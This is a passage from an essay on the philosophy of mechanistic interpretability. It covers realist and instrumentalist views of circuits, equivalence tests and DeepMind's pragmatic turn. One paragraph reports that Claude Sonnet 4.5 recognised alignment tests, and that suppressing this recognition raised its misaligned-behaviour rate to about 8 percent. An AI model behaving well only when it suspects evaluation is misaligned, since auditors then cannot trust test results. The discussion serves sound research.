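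They adapt an argument for scientific realism associated with the philosopher Hilary Putnam. According to Putnam, the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use this reasoning twice:

1. Neural networks make accurate predictions about new data.
2. This would be a miracle if their internal structures did not correspond, at least roughly, to structures in the world.
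3. So these networks contain real representations, and there is an ur-explanation to find.
4. Suppose a researcher's explanation successfully predicts the network's activity at each layer, and this activity represents something.
5. This would be another miracle if the explanation did not roughly match the ur-explanation.
6. So the researcher's explanation is probably roughly right.

Good networks clearly predict new data well, but whether this would otherwise be a miracle is more debatable. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued that science succeeds because scientists discard theories that fail. Training similarly changes weights that predict badly. This explains why we end up with successful networks, but not why a particular network succeeds on data it has never seen, so the premise retains some force. However, correspondence with the world doesn't single out an algorithm, since both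 formulas for XOR correspond to XOR perfectly.

The claim about a second miracle depends on how researchers found their explanation. If they committed to it in advance and it then predicted the activity at every layer, its success would be unlikely to be a coincidence. Success is much less surprising if they searched through thousands of candidates or trained an eight-layer mapping. Networks with random weights can pass a swap test after such a search. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require more than passing swap tests, because an explanation must also match the activity at each layer. They suggest that the account of modular addition might meet this standard and acknowledge that some other explanations do worse.

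Uniqueness appears in none of the argument's six steps, only in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's summary of their conclusions. The argument therefore supports at most the claim that every successful network has at least one ur-explanation. To show that it has only one, they would need another premise, such as that two explanations are the same if they both match all the network's activity under every intervention. But the only explanation sure to meet that standard is the full trace of the network's arithmetic, which they consider a poor explanation. If explanations may leave things out, people can leave out different things and end up with different explanations.

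They also say that the best explanation depends on the interpreter's concepts and goals. For example, someone who uses a sparse autoencoder has already assumed that features are sparse and linear. There could still be a unique ur-explanation, but only if it can differ from the best explanation for a given interpreter.

### When two interpretations are equivalent

There may be fewer rival circuits to choose from if many of them give the same explanation in different words. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* proposes that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

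The paper offers a way to test whether two models, A and B, share an interpretation without first working out what it is. Researchers alter parts of A that lie outside its circuit, which should produce a variant that runs the same algorithm. They then check whether A's activity is more similar to the variant's or to B's, measured by how well a linear formula can convert one into the other. They do the same starting from B. If the models share an interpretation, each should be closer to its own variant about half the time and to the other model the rest of the time, which gives a score close to 1. If each model is always closer to its own variant, the score is 0.

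The method worked well on networks with known algorithms. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four hand-written algorithms sorted the list first, and two used counting. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm had high scores. Pairs with different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average, while a network that sorts and one that counts scored only 0.01. So whether two ways of sorting are the same algorithm depends partly on how much detail we include.

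On indirect object identification, the average score was 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family and 0.13 between families. This agrees with earlier studies, which found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models. But the researchers used those circuits to decide which parts to alter, so the agreement is not fully independent evidence.

This definition can eliminate rivals that differ only in wording. It can't always determine which algorithm a particular network runs, because two algorithms may share some implementations without sharing all of them. Méloux and colleagues found networks like this, which implement more than one algorithm.

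### Several patterns at once

Dennett would accept some of the remaining rivals. In his example, Jones and Brown can each bet on a real pattern in the same dots, and two circuits could likewise each describe a real pattern in the same network.

This seems right for descriptions that include different amounts of detail. "The model suppresses the repeated name" and a list of what each head does can both be true of GPT-2 small. Méloux and colleagues also mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but predict the same experimental results. If two accounts of a network agreed this completely, even about every possible intervention, it would be hard to say what made only one of them true.

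Many rival circuits, however, make different predictions that nobody has tested. The neuron whose activity is 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 is an example. If the rest of the network treats it as an OR gate, 0.5 and 0.9 both mean 1, so replacing one with the other should make no difference to later computation. If the network treats it as an AND gate, 0.1 and 0.5 should be interchangeable. If both replacements make a difference, the neuron carries the number of 1s and both readings are too crude. Researchers should try such interventions before concluding that both patterns are equally real.

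### Circuits as tools

Another response is to stop asking which algorithm is the true one. Instrumentalism is the view that a theory is a tool for prediction and control, not a description of hidden reality. An instrumentalist about interpretability would treat a circuit as a summary. On this view, if two circuits predict a model's behaviour equally well, researchers can use whichever is more convenient. Residual error matters only if it spoils a prediction or intervention they care about.

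Instrumentalism need not excuse low standards, because an instrumentalist has to say what a circuit is for and discard it if it doesn't do that job. Méloux and colleagues point to a dispute about whether swaps can mislead researchers by activating pathways that are normally dormant. Defenders of the method replied, in part, that its explanations still let people predict and manipulate the model, which is enough if those are the goals.

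Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, moved in this direction in late 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the team had given up its focus on completely reverse-engineering networks and would instead measure progress on "proxy tasks", objective tests connected to a practical goal in AI safety. Introducing an interview with Nanda that year, the podcaster Robert Wiblin reported Nanda's view that the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead".

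The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was one reason for the change. During 2024 it had reduced the autoencoders' approximation error without learning much about whether they revealed a model's real features. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asks, "what does lower but still non-zero error mean?" The team learned more from practical tests. For example, it had expected classifiers based on these autoencoders to handle unfamiliar data better, but this was mostly false.

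The post's main example of success concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Anthropic's alignment tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to zero, but it had also become better at recognising tests. When researchers found a direction in its activity associated with this recognition and subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8 percent. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) used this case to argue that simple methods can work better than complicated ones.

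But the case also shows why control may not be enough. The auditors wanted to know how the model would behave when it did not suspect a test. The 8 percent figure is evidence about this only if the subtraction worked by removing the suspicion. If the subtraction also made bad behaviour more likely in some other way, the figure could be misleading. So the auditors still need a true claim about what the direction does, though not a complete account of the model.

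Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, are more pessimistic about circuits, even as summaries. They doubt that anyone could reduce the behaviour of a large model, whose weights take up terabytes, to a paragraph. They argue that a short explanation inevitably loses unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They cite a study of DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, in which researchers took months to find the components behind one task. Those components performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

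The comparison with terabytes applies to a whole model, while a circuit usually describes one behaviour. The point about unusual cases is stronger, and it counts against summaries at least as much as against claims of truth, because someone who relies on a summary for safety needs to know where it fails. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to study patterns across many neurons from the top down and use them to steer a model. But this doesn't avoid the problem of parasite features, since a direction that steers a model may not be one the model normally uses.

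*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* accepts the appeal of the pragmatic approach but objects to judging interpretability research by its effect on chosen safety tasks. The DeepMind team itself does not say that ambitious work should stop, and concedes that such work might succeed with more time and investment.

### Do "true algorithm" and "good summary" predict different things?

If calling a circuit the true algorithm led to the same expectations as calling it a convenient summary, the dispute with instrumentalists would be only about words. A difference could appear in three places.

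**New inputs.** A summary has to work only for the inputs its users care about. Someone who says that a network runs an algorithm expects it to do so on other inputs that use the same mechanism. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested the eight-layer mappings for Pythia on names that were not in the mappings' training data, accuracy was low. A mechanism for finding the indirect object should not depend on which names researchers used to look for it, so the low accuracy is evidence against the claim that they had found one. An instrumentalist could still use the mappings for the original names.

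The new inputs have to differ in the right way, because the mappings worked on unseen examples with familiar names even in random networks. Success on an ordinary test set is therefore weak evidence of a mechanism. Failure isn't conclusive evidence against one, because a network may use another mechanism outside a certain range, as Gemma seems to do for items in the middle of a list.

Under new interventions, the two claims can differ even on the original inputs. The parasite feature in Llama worked well for changing an answer by 10. If the model also used the feature to carry, removing it should have made many sums wrong. About 45 percent of sums involve a carry if all pairs of final digits are equally common, so a model that never carried would get about 55 percent right. When Sutter, Yao and colleagues removed the two-dimensional space containing the feature, accuracy fell from 99.1 to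 98.8 percent. Removing random spaces of the same size left accuracy at about 99.1 percent.

The feature can therefore be used to control the answer, but the model doesn't normally use it to find the answer. Other components might have compensated when the feature was removed, so the test isn't decisive on its own, but its result is consistent with the separate diagonals. An instrumentalist can accept all of this by requiring a good summary to predict the effects of removal too. But the more interventions a summary has to cover, the less this position differs from the claim that the summary describes the mechanism.

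**Agreement between independent methods.** In the early twentieth century, the physicist Jean Perrin helped persuade sceptics that atoms exist by collecting more than a dozen estimates of the number of molecules in a fixed amount of a substance. The estimates came from very different phenomena and roughly agreed, which would have been a strange coincidence if molecules had been only a convenient fiction.

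The best example in circuit research is modular addition, where the same few frequencies appear in a network's weights, neuron activity and logits. If the network really uses those frequencies, that would explain the agreement. An instrumentalist can use the result but has no obvious reason to expect the agreement.

Methods that share an assumption can agree and still be wrong. A linear probe would find gender in a model's activity, and a linear search would find a direction that seems to make gender control the verb, but both methods assume linearity, so their results do not confirm each other. Agreement also supports only what the methods agree on. The weights, activity and logits all show that a network uses certain frequencies to add, but researchers had to look more closely at the neurons to tell whether it was running the Clock or the Pizza algorithm.
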